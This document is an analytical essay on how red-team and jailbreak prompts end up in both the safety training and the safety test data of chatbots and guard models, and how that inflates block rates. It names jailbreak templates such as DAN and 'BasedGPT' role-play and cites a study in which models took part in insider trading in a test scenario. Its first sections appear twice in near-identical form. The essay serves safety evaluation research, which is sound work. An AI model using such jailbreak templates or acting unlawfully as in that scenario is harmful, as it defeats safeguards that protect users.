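# Overlap between a developer's safety training data and its safety evaluation data

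## How red-team prompts end up in both training and testing

Companies that build chatbots on large language models try to keep them from helping with things like fraud, weapons and harassment. They attack their own systems to find where those protections fail, a practice known as red teaming. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the definition from a 2023 US executive order: "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The attackers may be employees, outside specialists or another model that writes attacks automatically. They produce mostly text, in the form of prompts that drew a harmful answer from the system.

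A developer can use red-team prompts for both training and testing. If the same or closely related prompts appear in both, the test may be easier than a new attack of the kind it is meant to represent, and the score will then overstate how well the safeguard works. Overlap means any dependence between training and test data that has this effect.

The two most important safeguards are refusal training and guard models. In refusal training, the developer trains the chatbot on harmful prompts, usually paired with examples of a good refusal. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, so the system can intervene when the chatbot would have complied.

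The simplest measure of either safeguard is the block rate, the share of harmful test prompts that it refuses or flags. The miss rate is one minus the block rate, and papers on attacks usually report something close to it as the "attack success rate". Neither number means much alone, since a guard that flags everything has a perfect block rate. Evaluators therefore also test harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?", an example from *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit* (Dziri, 2024). Many papers combine both kinds of error in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged prompts that are harmful and the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags. Others report AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect, and the result doesn't depend on where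 the developer sets the cut-off for blocking.

All these figures describe only the prompts in the test. To estimate how the model handles other prompts, the developer has to split the data and keep the test portion out of training. In its guidance for developers, Google applies this rule to classifiers as well as the main model, and warns that the results may otherwise not represent queries unlike the training data.

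### One prompt's path through a developer

Most attacks have two easily separated parts: the underlying request, which is what the attacker wants, and the attack template, which is the reusable text around it, often a role-play. Dziri gives a sample template that tells ChatGPT to answer first as itself and then as "BasedGPT", a character with no concern for law or ethics. The user can then add any question. Test builders also mix templates and requests. One of the safety tests in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, pairs templates from the well-known "Do Anything Now" (DAN) family with requests adapted from HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests.

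Suppose, as a harmless example, that a developer forbids its chatbot to give out a certain plum jam recipe. The chatbot refuses when asked directly. A red-teamer then tells it to play an old cook on her last day at work, dictating her notes to an apprentice, and the chatbot gives the recipe. The red-teamer logs the prompt and reply with a category, a risk level and a note on why the reply is a problem. These are roughly the fields that Ahmad and colleagues list for OpenAI's campaigns. Someone at the company then checks the case against policy and labels it a violation.

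One example is not enough, so an engineer has a language model write 300 variants. Some replace the cook with a retiring chemist or the jam with chutney, and some are in French. Two hundred go into refusal training, sixty train the guard model, and forty go into the test suite. No prompt appears twice. A month later, the retrained chatbot refuses 39 of the 40 test prompts, a block rate of 97.5%. That rate fairly describes how the chatbot now handles prompts like these, but it is much weaker evidence of how it would handle a request written in cipher or a long conversation that gradually builds up to the request.

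Ahmad and colleagues report that for DALL-E 3, its image generator, OpenAI used red-team prompts as seeds for automated tests and had GPT-4 write synthetic data from them.

Developers have good reasons to reuse red-team prompts. Hiring skilled attackers takes money and time, and prolonged exposure to vile material can harm them. Ahmad and colleagues call red teaming "resource intensive", so they urge developers to turn its findings into repeatable tests wherever they can. Automated attacks can also be slow to produce. *WildTeaming at Scale*, a 2024 paper discussed in detail below, reports that one older optimisation method takes about 15 hours on a high-end graphics processor to produce 30 candidate attacks for a single request.

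## How red-team prompts end up in both training and testing

Companies that build chatbots on large language models try to keep them from helping with harms such as fraud, weapons and harassment. They attack their own systems to find out where those protections fail, a practice known as red teaming. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) uses the definition from a 2023 US executive order, "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". The attackers may be employees, outside specialists or another model that writes attacks automatically. Red teaming produces mostly text, in the form of prompts that drew a harmful answer from the system.

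A developer can use red-team prompts for both training and testing. If the same or closely related prompts are used for both, the test may be easier than a new attack of the kind it is meant to represent, in which case the score will overstate how well the safeguard works. Overlap means any dependence between training and test data that has this effect.

The two most important safeguards are refusal training and guard models. In refusal training, the developer trains the chatbot on harmful prompts, usually paired with examples of a good refusal. A guard model is a separate classifier that labels prompts or responses safe or unsafe, so the system can intervene when the chatbot would have complied with a harmful request.

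The simplest measure of either safeguard is the block rate, the share of harmful test prompts that it refuses or flags. The miss rate is one minus the block rate, and papers on attacks usually report something close to it, called the "attack success rate". Neither number is enough alone, since a guard that flags everything has a perfect block rate. Evaluators therefore include harmless prompts that look dangerous, such as "How do I kill a Python process?" (Dziri 2024, *The Ai2 Safety Toolkit*). Many papers combine both concerns in an F1 score, the harmonic mean of the share of flagged prompts that are harmful and the share of harmful prompts that the guard flags. Others report AUC, the chance that a classifier scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect, and the value doesn't depend on where the developer sets the cut-off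 for blocking.

These figures apply only to the prompts in the test. To learn anything about other prompts, the developer has to split the data and keep the test portion out of training. In its guidance for developers, Google applies this rule to classifiers as well as the main model, and warns that results may otherwise not reflect performance on queries unlike the training data.

### One prompt's path through a developer

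Most attacks consist of an underlying request, which is what the attacker wants, and an attack template, which is the reusable text around it, often a role-play. The two are easy to separate. Dziri gives a sample that tells ChatGPT to answer first as itself and then as "BasedGPT", a character with no concern for law or ethics, after which the user can add any question. Test builders also reuse templates with different requests. One of the safety tests in *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, pairs templates from the "Do Anything Now" (DAN) family with requests adapted from HarmBench, a public list of harmful requests.

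Suppose a developer forbids its chatbot to give out a certain plum jam recipe, a harmless stand-in for harmful content. The chatbot refuses a direct request but gives the recipe when a red-teamer tells it to play an old cook dictating her notes to an apprentice. The red-teamer logs the prompt and reply with a category, a risk level and a note on how they judged the risk. These are roughly the fields that Ahmad and colleagues list for OpenAI's red-teaming campaigns. Someone at the company then checks the case against policy and labels it a violation.

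One example is not much to work with, so an engineer has a language model write 300 variants of the prompt. The model changes the retiring cook to a retiring chemist and the jam to chutney, and writes some variants in French. Two hundred go into refusal training, 60 into training the guard model, and 40 into the test suite, with no prompt appearing twice. A month later, the retrained chatbot refuses 39 of the 40 test prompts, a block rate of 97.5%. That rate fairly describes how the chatbot now handles variants of this prompt, but it is much weaker evidence of how it would handle a request written in cipher or a long conversation that gradually leads up to the same request.

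The jam example is invented, but OpenAI took similar steps with DALL-E 3, its image generator. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the company used red-team prompts as seeds for automated tests and had GPT-4 write synthetic data from them.

Developers have good reasons to reuse attacks. Skilled attackers are expensive to hire, their work takes time, and spending their days with vile material can harm them. Ahmad and colleagues call red teaming "resource intensive" and therefore urge developers to turn its findings into evaluations wherever they can. Automated methods can also be slow. *WildTeaming at Scale* (2024), a paper on automatic red teaming, reports that one older optimisation method takes about 15 hours on a high-end graphics processor to produce 30 candidate attacks for a single request.

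Developers also have a duty to fix the flaws they know about, even if doing so contaminates a test. OpenAI's red-teamers found a class of "visual synonyms" that got past DALL-E's defences against sexually explicit images, and the company strengthened those defences before release. The problem arises when someone uses a score on the repaired cases to predict how the model will handle new ones.

### Four routes to overlap

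Overlap arises when a developer draws training and test data from the same log of red-team prompts, trains a model on test items it previously failed, uses the same generator to produce both sets, or trains and tests on the same public attack collections.

Red-team prompts reach both training and testing most directly through a shared log. Ahmad and colleagues report that testers found GPT-4o's voice mode would sometimes imitate the user's voice, and that data from this red teaming informed both the mitigations and the evaluations for the behaviour. The same recordings were not necessarily used for both. A developer can keep training and test examples separate. The team in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026), which runs a guard model in production, built tests for six new threats from live traffic, excluding the 30 or more examples per threat that had seeded its training data. Similar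 attacks from the same wave could still appear in both sets. The team also added a set of reproduced attacks to check that its gains did not depend on its own traffic.

Developers routinely return failed items to training. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (Haider, Perez-Becker and colleagues, 2024) describes Microsoft's "break-fix" cycle, in which the Phi-3 models went through several rounds of dataset curation, training, benchmarking, red teaming and identifying vulnerabilities. Because the cycle includes benchmarking, benchmark results can influence the next round even if nobody copies a benchmark prompt into the training data. Similarly, *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) says that a two-week exercise found risky behaviours in the later Phi-4 and that further safety training addressed them.

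*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025) argues that because nobody can guarantee safety outright, repeated rounds of red teaming and repair are a way to make a system harder to break. That seems right as engineering, but using the results to measure safety takes more care. *PyRIT* (2024), which describes the toolkit that Microsoft's red team used, reports a significant fall in harmful output from Phi-3 after several rounds. If the prompts that exposed a failure are also used to test its repair, such a fall shows that the repair worked on those prompts, but it is weak evidence of how the model would handle new attacks.

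### WildTeaming: one generator on both sides

Commercial developers publish little of their safety training data, so the clearest example of the same method generating both training and test prompts comes from an open project. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) and three universities built WildTeaming, an automatic red-teaming method, and used it to make WildJailbreak, a public set of 262,000 prompts with responses for safety training. *WildTeaming at Scale* describes the method and the dataset in enough detail to trace what the training and test prompts have in common.

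The method starts from two public logs of real conversations with chatbots, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. The researchers took conversations that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged and kept the roughly 16,850 prompts that drew a harmful answer from a lightly safety-trained model. They read some 200 of these and identified 35 jailbreak tactics, such as adding a fictional disclaimer or dictating the first sentence of the answer. GPT-4 then separated the underlying request from the tactics in every prompt and named new tactics as it found them. This produced about 105,000 tactics, which the researchers grouped by similar definition into 5,688 clusters.

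A language model creates each attack by rewriting a plain harmful request to use a few sampled tactics. Two filters discard rewrites that have drifted off topic or lost their harmful intent. WildJailbreak contains 82,728 of these adversarial harmful prompts and 50,050 plain ("vanilla") ones. It also includes similar numbers of harmless prompts in both styles to discourage needless refusals.

The researchers built the test set with the same process. Its 2,000 harmful prompts use requests from HarmBench that do not appear in the training data, and the researchers replaced stock openings such as "Imagine you are" with synonyms. They also kept only attacks that worked on at least one of several weak models, which makes the test harder. But the tactics for both training and testing came from the 500 most common clusters, so the test pairs new requests with largely familiar tactics, much as in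 the jam example. The paper acknowledges this by describing the test as measuring "in-distribution performance".

The researchers then fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model on general instructions, with different safety data added. They tested it on WildJailbreak's test set and on DAN prompts, among others.

| Safety data added | Miss rate, DAN | Miss rate, WildJailbreak test |
|---|---|---|
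| None | 66.0% | 71.0% |
| Older public sets, including DAN prompts | 27.3% | 67.7% |
| WildJailbreak | 14.0% | 1.7% |

Without safety data, the model did about equally badly on both tests. Training on WildJailbreak nearly eliminated misses on WildJailbreak's own test, but one in seven DAN prompts still got through. The older public data, which contained DAN prompts, cut the miss rate by 39 points on DAN and by three points on WildJailbreak. The researchers attribute the older data's mediocre results to the quality of its responses. That may well explain the weak results overall, but it doesn't as easily explain why DAN improved so much more than the rest.

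The WildJailbreak gains are still real. Training on WildJailbreak gave better results than training on the mixture that contained DAN, even on DAN itself, so the model had learned something that carried over. The table cannot show how large the overlap effect is, because the tests differ in more than their distance from the training data.

A second Ai2 project, *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), also used WildTeaming, this time to generate the adversarial prompts in WildGuardMix, the dataset used to train its guard model. The test set began as a 1,725-item split of the same synthetic data, which human annotators then relabeled. When the team left the synthetic adversarial prompts out of training, F1 on the adversarial part of this test fell from 85.5 to 77.1, while the average over five public tests of prompt harmfulness fell only from 86.1 to 84.6. Part of this difference is expected,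 since the public tests contain fewer adversarial prompts and such training should help less on them. Part of it may come from the guard model having learned WildTeaming's style, but the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

### Public collections and their afterlife

Once a dataset is public, people who did not create it can use it for both training and testing. Rao and colleagues trained their model partly on existing red-team collections, including the prompts in AegisSafetyTrain, and tested it on the companion dataset, AegisSafetyTest. Their model scored 89.4 on that test to GPT-4's 84.4, its widest lead over GPT-4 on five public tests of prompt harmfulness. This lead is consistent with overlap but does not prove it, because the model may instead have learned the dataset's particular definition of harmful.

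*Tulu 3* (2024), on another open model from Ai2, describes safety training with 50,000 prompts each from WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix. The developers searched their training data for matches with their safety tests and removed 0.7% of WildJailbreak and 1.1% of WildGuardMix. They also removed 5.4% of a subset of WildChat, which they had included as ordinary conversation. A developer who checks only the data labelled "safety" can therefore miss data with a higher rate of overlap.

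Prompts from public collections can also enter a test in rewritten form. *SSP-Bench* (2026) used a model to write new test prompts from existing red-team collections and reports of real incidents. The model was instructed not to copy the sources and to write prompts that cover "the same or related harms". A chatbot trained on those collections would already have seen many of the underlying requests in different wording.

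WildJailbreak has become a standard resource, but researchers disagree about what its test set measures. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes reinforcement learning on WildJailbreak's training prompts, followed by a safety evaluation on its 2,000 harmful test prompts. The team did not use its own guard model as a judge, to avoid gaming the metric, but the same generator produced both the training and test prompts. *ReSI* (2026) also uses WildJailbreak for both training and testing, labels the result "in-distribution safety" and lists separate tests for other attacks.

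*A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails* (2026) reports on a guard model trained on WildGuardMix and tested on WildJailbreak. The paper calls this "an out-of-domain evaluation", although the adversarial prompts in both datasets come from WildTeaming. A reply to a reviewer of *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* (2026) acknowledges that the same two datasets both draw on WildChat and that training and test are therefore "not fully independent".

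## Kinds of overlap and the claims each one weakens

People disagree about whether WildJailbreak is an independent test of a guard trained on WildGuardMix, partly because they use terms differently. The answer also depends on what the developer wants to conclude from the score.

Researchers in other fields have encountered overlap, which they call leakage. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) collected 20 earlier papers that had found errors in machine-learning research. All 20 reported leakage, and together they identified 329 affected papers across 17 fields. Kapoor and Narayanan sort leakage into eight types in three groups: researchers fail to separate training data from test data, the model uses information it should not have, or the test data does not come from the population the claim is about.

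Several of the eight types have close counterparts in safety testing. One is plain duplication. Another is oversampling before the split, where researchers multiply rare examples and then divide the data, as the engineer in the jam example did by writing 300 variants and then splitting them. A third is "nonindependence". In one histopathology study, researchers claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients, but they trained and tested on different observations of the same patients. Prompts written by one red-teamer can resemble each other in the same way that observations of one patient do.

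Language model researchers usually call the problem contamination and define it more narrowly. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) count only leaks that reveal the correct label for a test example, and generally exclude training on test inputs without their answers. That exclusion rarely applies to safety data, because safety training prompts normally come with a refusal or a label.

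### From identical prompts to shared choices

The kinds of overlap below are ordered from closest to loosest. In each example, the developer has trained on the prompt in which an old cook dictates her plum jam recipe to an apprentice.

1. Both sets contain an identical prompt.
2. The test contains a near-duplicate, which differs only in small changes of wording, format or language. The apprentice becomes a trainee, for instance.
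3. The test uses the same template with a new request. The cook now dictates a forbidden recipe for pickled beetroot.
4. The test puts the same request in a new template. The user asks for the plum jam recipe as comments in a computer program.
5. The test prompt has a new template and a new request, but it comes from the same dataset, author or generator as the training prompts.
6. The two sets have no text in common, but the developer looked at test results when making training choices, such as which data to keep.

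Identical prompts are the only kind of overlap with a sharp boundary. For other kinds, *Does Data Contamination Detection Work (Well) for LLMs?* (2024) uses a function that takes two texts and returns 1 if they count as the same and 0 if they don't. A developer's claim of "no near-duplicates" therefore applies only to the function chosen to check for them.

The list is ordered by how much the prompts have in common, which is a poor guide to how much the overlap raises a score. Palavalli and colleagues continued pretraining GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, on test examples altered in various ways, and compared the results with models trained on new examples from the same dataset. On summarisation the two groups mostly scored about the same, so data from the same source helped roughly as much as the test examples. Fine-tuning directly on the test examples gave the highest scores. Refusal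 training is a kind of fine-tuning, so identical prompts may matter more there than they did in pretraining.

*ConStat* (Dekoninck, Müller and Vechev, 2024) defines contamination by its effect, as a higher score on a benchmark than the model's results on a similar reference benchmark would predict, given how other models do on both. It ranks contamination as most severe when the model fails on reworded questions, less severe when it fails on new questions of the same sort, and mildest when it fails on a different benchmark for the same task. This ranking makes sense for comparing models at school mathematics but suits safeguards less well, because attackers have no reason to stay close to a benchmark, and a guard that stops only one generator's attacks has a serious weakness.

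Some evidence suggests that a shared source affects trained refusals. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) compared which jailbreak prompts succeeded against models before and after a change of safety data. Almost all of the shift was in prompts from WildJailbreak, which is consistent with the removal of WildJailbreak's training prompts from the safety data. The researchers added this breakdown after seeing the data and tried only one alternative set of safety data, so the evidence is suggestive at most.

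### Separating the template from the request

Biologists who predict whether two molecules interact have a similar problem, because each test item is a pair and either half may have appeared in training. Park and Marcotte showed that prediction methods perform differently depending on which halves did. *An integration of deep learning with feature embedding for protein–protein interaction prediction* follows them in using three classes of test pair, with both proteins seen, one seen or neither. *Uncover miRNA-Disease Association by Exploiting Global Network Similarity* uses four, because its pairs join two different kinds of thing, a small RNA molecule and a disease. Attack prompts also join two different kinds of thing, so they need four classes too.

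| | Request seen in training | Request new |
|---|---|---|
| **Template seen in training** | Does the safeguard still block material it was trained on? | Does it block a known template whatever the request? |
| **Template new** | Does it catch a known request in an unfamiliar disguise? | Does it block an attack when both parts are unfamiliar? |

The top-left cell includes repeated prompts and new combinations of a template and a request that were each in the training data. For example, a developer may have trained on the cook template and on a request for chutney, but never on the two together. In the top-right cell, a guard can get a perfect block rate by flagging the template's first line and ignoring the rest. Testers can check for this by putting harmless requests in the same template. A developer may decide that blocking every prompt that uses a template like DAN is fine, but then the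 test shows little about whether the guard can identify harmful requests.

A large test set can cover very little of this table. *Beyond AUROC* (2026), a study of jailbreak detectors, found that one public set of attacks repeated the same request and varied mainly in the suffix, a string added to the end to make the model comply. The study rebuilt the set with 850 different requests, using the same attack construction. It also ran the requests without the suffix, which helps separate a detector's response to the request from its response to the attack.

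The task instructions and tool descriptions in a prompt need separate checks for overlap. *StepGuard* (2026), a paper on a guard for AI agents that use software tools, found low similarity between its training and test data when it compared only the task instructions, and higher similarity when it included the tool descriptions. The paper notes that similarity alone cannot show whether the overlap helped the model. When the researchers trained on filtered data, they found no systematic drop in performance.

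Even a test in the bottom-right cell can be much easier than a test on prompts from other people. *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (2026) studies attacks that try to override a model's instructions. It assembled some of these attacks from a small set of parts, such as six opening phrases and five ways of encoding text. The paper added 24 training examples made from some of the parts, then tested the classifier on about 147 attacks per run that used only the other parts, along with 418 harmless prompts. Accuracy rose from 80.6% to 97.6%. It was 97.2% on attacks that reused the training parts, so familiar parts gave the classifier no visible advantage. But on a public dataset of human-written examples, the paper's fine-tuned classifier caught fewer than half of the injections.

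### Three claims

A developer may want a test to support any of three claims: that an old failure stays fixed; that the safeguard covers known attacks, including new uses of them; or that it resists attacks whose methods the developer has not seen. Overlap that is essential for testing one claim can invalidate a test of another.

| Overlap | An old failure stays fixed | Known attacks are covered | New attacks are resisted |
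|---|---|---|---|
| Identical prompt | Needed | Harmful, unless users paste whole prompts | Fatal |
| Near-duplicate | Useful | Harmful, unless users change as little | Fatal |
| Same template, new request | Little effect | Needed | Fatal if the template is the method |
| Same request, new template | Little effect | Little effect | Harmful |
| Same dataset, author or generator | Little effect | Harmful if real attacks look different | Harmful |
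| Choices based on test results | Little effect | Harmful | Harmful |

Software engineers call a test that reruns old failures a regression test. Such a test is meant to overlap with the training data used to fix those failures. If a developer removed every prompt that matched the training data, the test could no longer show whether an old failure had returned. Near-duplicates are also useful, since a model can learn to refuse one exact string and still answer a slightly altered version. But averaging these prompts into a general block rate is a mistake, because they raise the rate by an amount that depends on their share of the test.

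Evidence against one kind of overlap does not rule out the others. *SoK* (2026), a study of jailbreak robustness, tested whether newer models do well because HarmBench was in their training data. The researchers fine-tuned two older models directly on HarmBench, which made them more robust but left them far behind the newest models. They therefore credit most of the recent progress to better training data, alignment and red teaming. This is a good argument against leaked requests as the main explanation, but it has much less bearing on whether the newer models were trained on the attack templates or whether their developers tuned them against similar tests.

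### Hard cases

A translated prompt is a near-duplicate under the definition above. The contamination literature mostly agrees, and *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) cites work that treats even simple rewording or translation as contamination. But translation is also a way to attack a model. *Beyond AUROC* includes translation into Zulu among its twelve families of jailbreak, because safety training in one language may not carry over to another. If a developer trained only on English, translating the training prompts into Zulu is a sensible way to test whether the model's refusals hold in that language, but the translations cannot also count as new requests. Once the developer has trained on Zulu translations, further Zulu translations test a known attack.

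Overlap can occur without any copying between the two sets. Two red-teamers who have never met may each write down the same famous jailbreak, with one prompt going into training and the other into the test. A log of authors and dates would list two independent sources, but the test is still easier because both people drew on the same public prompt. Splitting the data by author would miss this overlap, though a search for matching text would catch it. For the claim about known attacks, the coincidence is a reason to keep the prompt in the test, because it suggests that real users will send it too.

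A similar problem arises in *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026), which studies how jailbreaks appear in a model's internal activity. The researchers learned to separate jailbreaks from harmless prompts on one public dataset, then tested on 100 of each from a collection called In the Wild Jailbreak Prompts. They describe the test data as distinct from the training data, but also note that the training jailbreaks came from that same collection. Without a check for repeated prompts and templates, the test supports a claim about that collection and not much beyond it.

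#### WildGuard

WildGuard is harder to judge because Rao and colleagues took more care. To make the training data, they gave GPT-4 narrow topics within 13 categories of harm and had it write plain harmful requests. They removed requests that shared too many three-word sequences with others, then used WildTeaming to turn plain requests into adversarial ones. Three people labelled each item in the test split.

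The human labels make the test's answers more independent of GPT-4, but the test prompts still share a generator, topics and a pool of tactics with the training data. The team split the data by prompt-response pair, so a plain request could be in the training set and its adversarial rewrite in the test set, unless the team also kept the two together, which the paper does not mention.

Palavalli and colleagues would not call any of this contamination, because they consider training on a task's own training set an ordinary way to learn the task. That is reasonable if the task is to recognise prompts like WildTeaming's, but such training counts as overlap through a shared source when the claim is about new attacks.

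*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* tried to measure how much this familiarity helps on WildJailbreak. It selected 412 prompts that shared little wording with WildGuardMix and used attack strategies it describes as absent from that dataset. F1 fell by only two to three points. However, the paper lists fictional framing as one of the absent strategies, while Rao and colleagues print a training example from a "creative writer" working on a mystery novel. WildTeaming also generated all 412 prompts. The small drop is decent evidence that shared wording matters little, but it doesn't show how much the shared generator matters.

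The problem is more serious when people use the test to rank guards from different developers. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* compares WildGuard with other guard models by their average F1 on WildGuardTest, ToxicChat and XSTest. WildGuard's training data has ties to all three tests. ToxicChat consists of prompts from a public chatbot demo run by the research group LMSYS, and WildGuard trained partly on prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M. Removing the real-user prompts from its training data lowered its F1 on ToxicChat by 10.3 points. XSTest checks for needless refusals, and Rao and colleagues modelled some of WildGuard's harmless training prompts on XSTest's ten categories. These ties are not improper, and rival guards may have similar ones that their developers have not published. But WildGuard's average is weaker evidence of how it handles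 unfamiliar prompts than the same average would be for a guard with no such ties.

#### HARC

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) presents a fine-tuning method that links a model's internal signal for harmful content to its signal for refusal. The paper tests the method against four types of attack, using requests from *JailbreakBench* (2024), a public set of 100 requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, the average attack score fell from 0.430 to 0.092 on a scale from 0 to 1.

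The contamination check in Appendix D.8 of the paper found that HARC's harmful training data contains none of the prompts from the four attack test sets. A second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, "overlaps in topic but not in exact prompt". It was used to train one of the rival models and a combined version of HARC, but not HARC on its own.

The check rules out little beyond identical prompts. Each attack method rewrites or wraps the request, so the finished prompt would almost never match a plain training prompt, even if the underlying request were the same. Comparing the underlying requests is more useful. Of JailbreakBench's 100 requests, 18 come from an older list called AdvBench, 27 come from a set that later became part of HarmBench, and the other 55 are original.

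HARC's harmful training prompts come from *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024), which discarded prompts scoring above 0.3 on BLEU, a measure of shared word sequences, against HarmBench's standard requests. This gives the 27 some protection. The AdvBench requests are more concerning, because Chua and colleagues use 300 AdvBench prompts to locate the model's signals for harm and refusal, which steer the training. They call these prompts "held-out", but Appendix D.8 does not mention them. AdvBench has 520 requests, so a random draw of 300 would include about ten of the 18 in JailbreakBench unless someone had removed them first.

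Ten familiar requests out of 100 could not by themselves account for the improvement. The attack templates also seem to be absent from HARC's training data, since the Circuit Breakers data consists of short harmful queries. The researchers studied two of the four attacks, PAIR and CodeAttack, while designing the method. But on Llama the two attacks they had not studied had the lowest final scores, 0.01 each, so there is no sign that studying the other two inflated the result. Overall, the test seems sounder than the check for contamination. But it covers only known attacks, and Chua and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test attacks designed to get around HARC.

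*Biomedical retrieval-augmented generation for relation classification*, a paper from another field, shows how to word such a check. It reports that its training pool and test set share no source articles, and it states explicitly that this does not rule out paraphrases.

### The argument that attackers reuse prompts too

A developer could accept all these distinctions and still argue that overlap is harmless, because real attackers repeat themselves as well. The argument has four premises and a conclusion:

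1. A safety test should estimate how often the safeguard will block the attacks it actually faces.
2. Most attackers copy jailbreaks that are already public.
3. The developer has trained on those jailbreaks.
4. Real attacks therefore overlap with the training data, just as the test prompts do.
5. So a test without overlap would be less realistic, and its block rate would be too low.

This argument has some merit. Kapoor and Narayanan's taxonomy allows for it, because dependence between training and test data counts as leakage unless the claim is about a population with "the same dependence structure". For example, a hospital that wants predictions only for its current patients can test on current patients. The second premise also has some support. The tactics that WildTeaming mined from real conversations fell into far fewer clusters, which suggests that many users relied on similar tricks.

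The argument is strongest when the developer samples recent attacks from its own traffic and keeps repeats at their natural frequency. The block rate on that sample is a fair estimate of the safeguard's current performance, and removing the repeats would make the estimate less accurate. The argument doesn't apply to a test built from leftover red-team prompts, because nobody chose its mix of old and new attacks to match what users send.

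Even in this form, the argument supports only the claim that the safeguard covers known attacks. Someone whose jailbreak fails can try another, and Dziri describes real users' tactics as very hard to defend against comprehensively because people "devise creative and diverse strategies". The relation between training data and traffic holds only until attackers change their methods. New attacks may also be a small share of attempts but a large share of successful ones.

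The second premise then weakens the developer's case, because if most attackers copy what works, a new jailbreak that succeeds will soon be common. To estimate how often new jailbreaks will succeed when first used, the developer needs to test on attacks unlike those in its training data.

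## How overlap raises the measured block rate

When a test mixes attacks that resemble the training data with attacks that don't, its block rate is an average of two different rates. Let c be the share of test prompts that overlap with the training data, s the block rate on those seen attacks and u the block rate on the new ones. In a test of N prompts, the safeguard blocks c·N·s seen attacks and (1 − c)·N·u new ones. Dividing the total by N gives the measured block rate, B:

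B = c·s + (1 − c)·u

Suppose 60% of a test overlaps with the training data, and the safeguard blocks 98% of seen attacks and 70% of new ones. The measured block rate is then B = 0.6 × 0.98 + 0.4 × 0.70 = 0.868. The developer reports a miss rate of 13.2%, although the safeguard misses 30% of new attacks. These numbers are invented, but a gap this large is plausible. The prompt-injection classifier described above did well on attacks built from unfamiliar parts but caught fewer than half of the human-written ones.

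Subtracting u from both sides gives B − u = c·(s − u). The measured block rate overstates the rate on new attacks by the overlapping share of the test multiplied by the difference between the block rates on seen and new attacks. Here that is 0.6 × 0.28, or about 17 percentage points. Overlap does not bias the estimate if the safeguard blocks new attacks as often as seen ones, and even a large difference has little effect if only 2% of the test overlaps.

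The overstatement can also reverse a ranking. A rival guard that blocks 80% of new attacks, and whose developer never trained on anything like this test, would score 0.80 and rank below the guard that scored 0.868. Comparisons between versions of one product can be misleading too. If a developer starts with no overlap and a score of 0.70, then trains on attacks like 60% of the test, the score can rise to 0.868 with no improvement on new attacks.

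### Bounding the rate on new attacks

People outside the company usually know B, may have a rough idea of c, and almost never know s. They can still work out a lower limit for u. Solving the formula for u gives u = (B − c·s)/(1 − c). Since s cannot exceed 1,

u ≥ (B − c)/(1 − c)

In the example this is (0.868 − 0.6)/0.4 = 0.67, slightly below the true 0.70. The limit falls quickly as the overlap grows:

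| Share of test that overlaps | Lowest possible block rate on new attacks, if B = 86.8% |
|---|---|
| 10% | 85.3% |
| 30% | 81.1% |
| 60% | 67.0% |
| 80% | 34.0% |
| 90% | No information (the formula gives −32%) |

At 90%, the seen attacks alone could account for the whole score, so the safeguard might block no new attacks. A developer with access to its own training data can improve on this bound by separately reporting the block rate on the prompts that don't overlap.

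*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), a study of general benchmarks, uses a harsher correction. The researchers gave four public base models some test questions and let them keep writing past the answer. If a model then wrote out another test item that was not in the input, in full and with its reference answer, they counted that item as leaked. They then marked every leaked item wrong and recomputed the scores. The average for one model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, fell from 85.2 to 68.6, which moved it from first place to last.

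In the notation above, the corrected score is (1 − c)·u, so it understates u whenever any items have leaked. ERNIE's score on the programming test HumanEval fell from 100 to 3.66 only because 96.3% of the problems had leaked; the model also solved all the problems that hadn't leaked. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the published figures imply that it got about 92% of leaked items right and about 86% of the rest. This gap is fairly small despite the large overlap, so c alone is a poor measure of inflation. The true gap may be larger, because the strict matching rule would miss some leaked items.

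### When seen attacks are harder to block

If seen attacks are at least as easy to block as new ones (s ≥ u), B is also an upper limit on u, because an average cannot be lower than the smaller of the two rates it combines. In the example, u must then lie between 67% and 86.8%.

It is usually reasonable to assume that a safeguard blocks seen attacks more often than new ones, since the developer trained it to block them. The assumption can fail if the seen attacks were unusually hard to block before training. Red-teamers save the prompts that work, and some of those may remain harder to block than an ordinary new attack even after training.

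*Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data*, a post on the blog aithos, claims that exposure to a published safety prompt can itself make a model fail. It tested a scenario from late 2023 that invites an assistant to take part in insider trading, along with 200 rewordings of various lengths, and ran each prompt 100 times on each model. Qwen 3 broke the law in about 31% of runs with the published wording, but almost never when the prompt was much shorter or much longer. Llama 3.3 broke the law in more than 85% of runs with the published wording, but almost never with the much shorter versions.

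This is weak evidence that exposure caused the failures. The study covers one scenario, and aithos inferred exposure from the models' training cut-off dates, some of which are community estimates. Claude Haiku 3, which should not have seen the prompt, also did worse on prompts close to the published wording. aithos suggests that the wording may be good at drawing out bad behaviour in such models. The same could be true of the newer ones, especially as researchers tend to publish prompts that work. Qwen 3 failed about as often on rewordings of similar length, so length or structure may matter more than the exact text.

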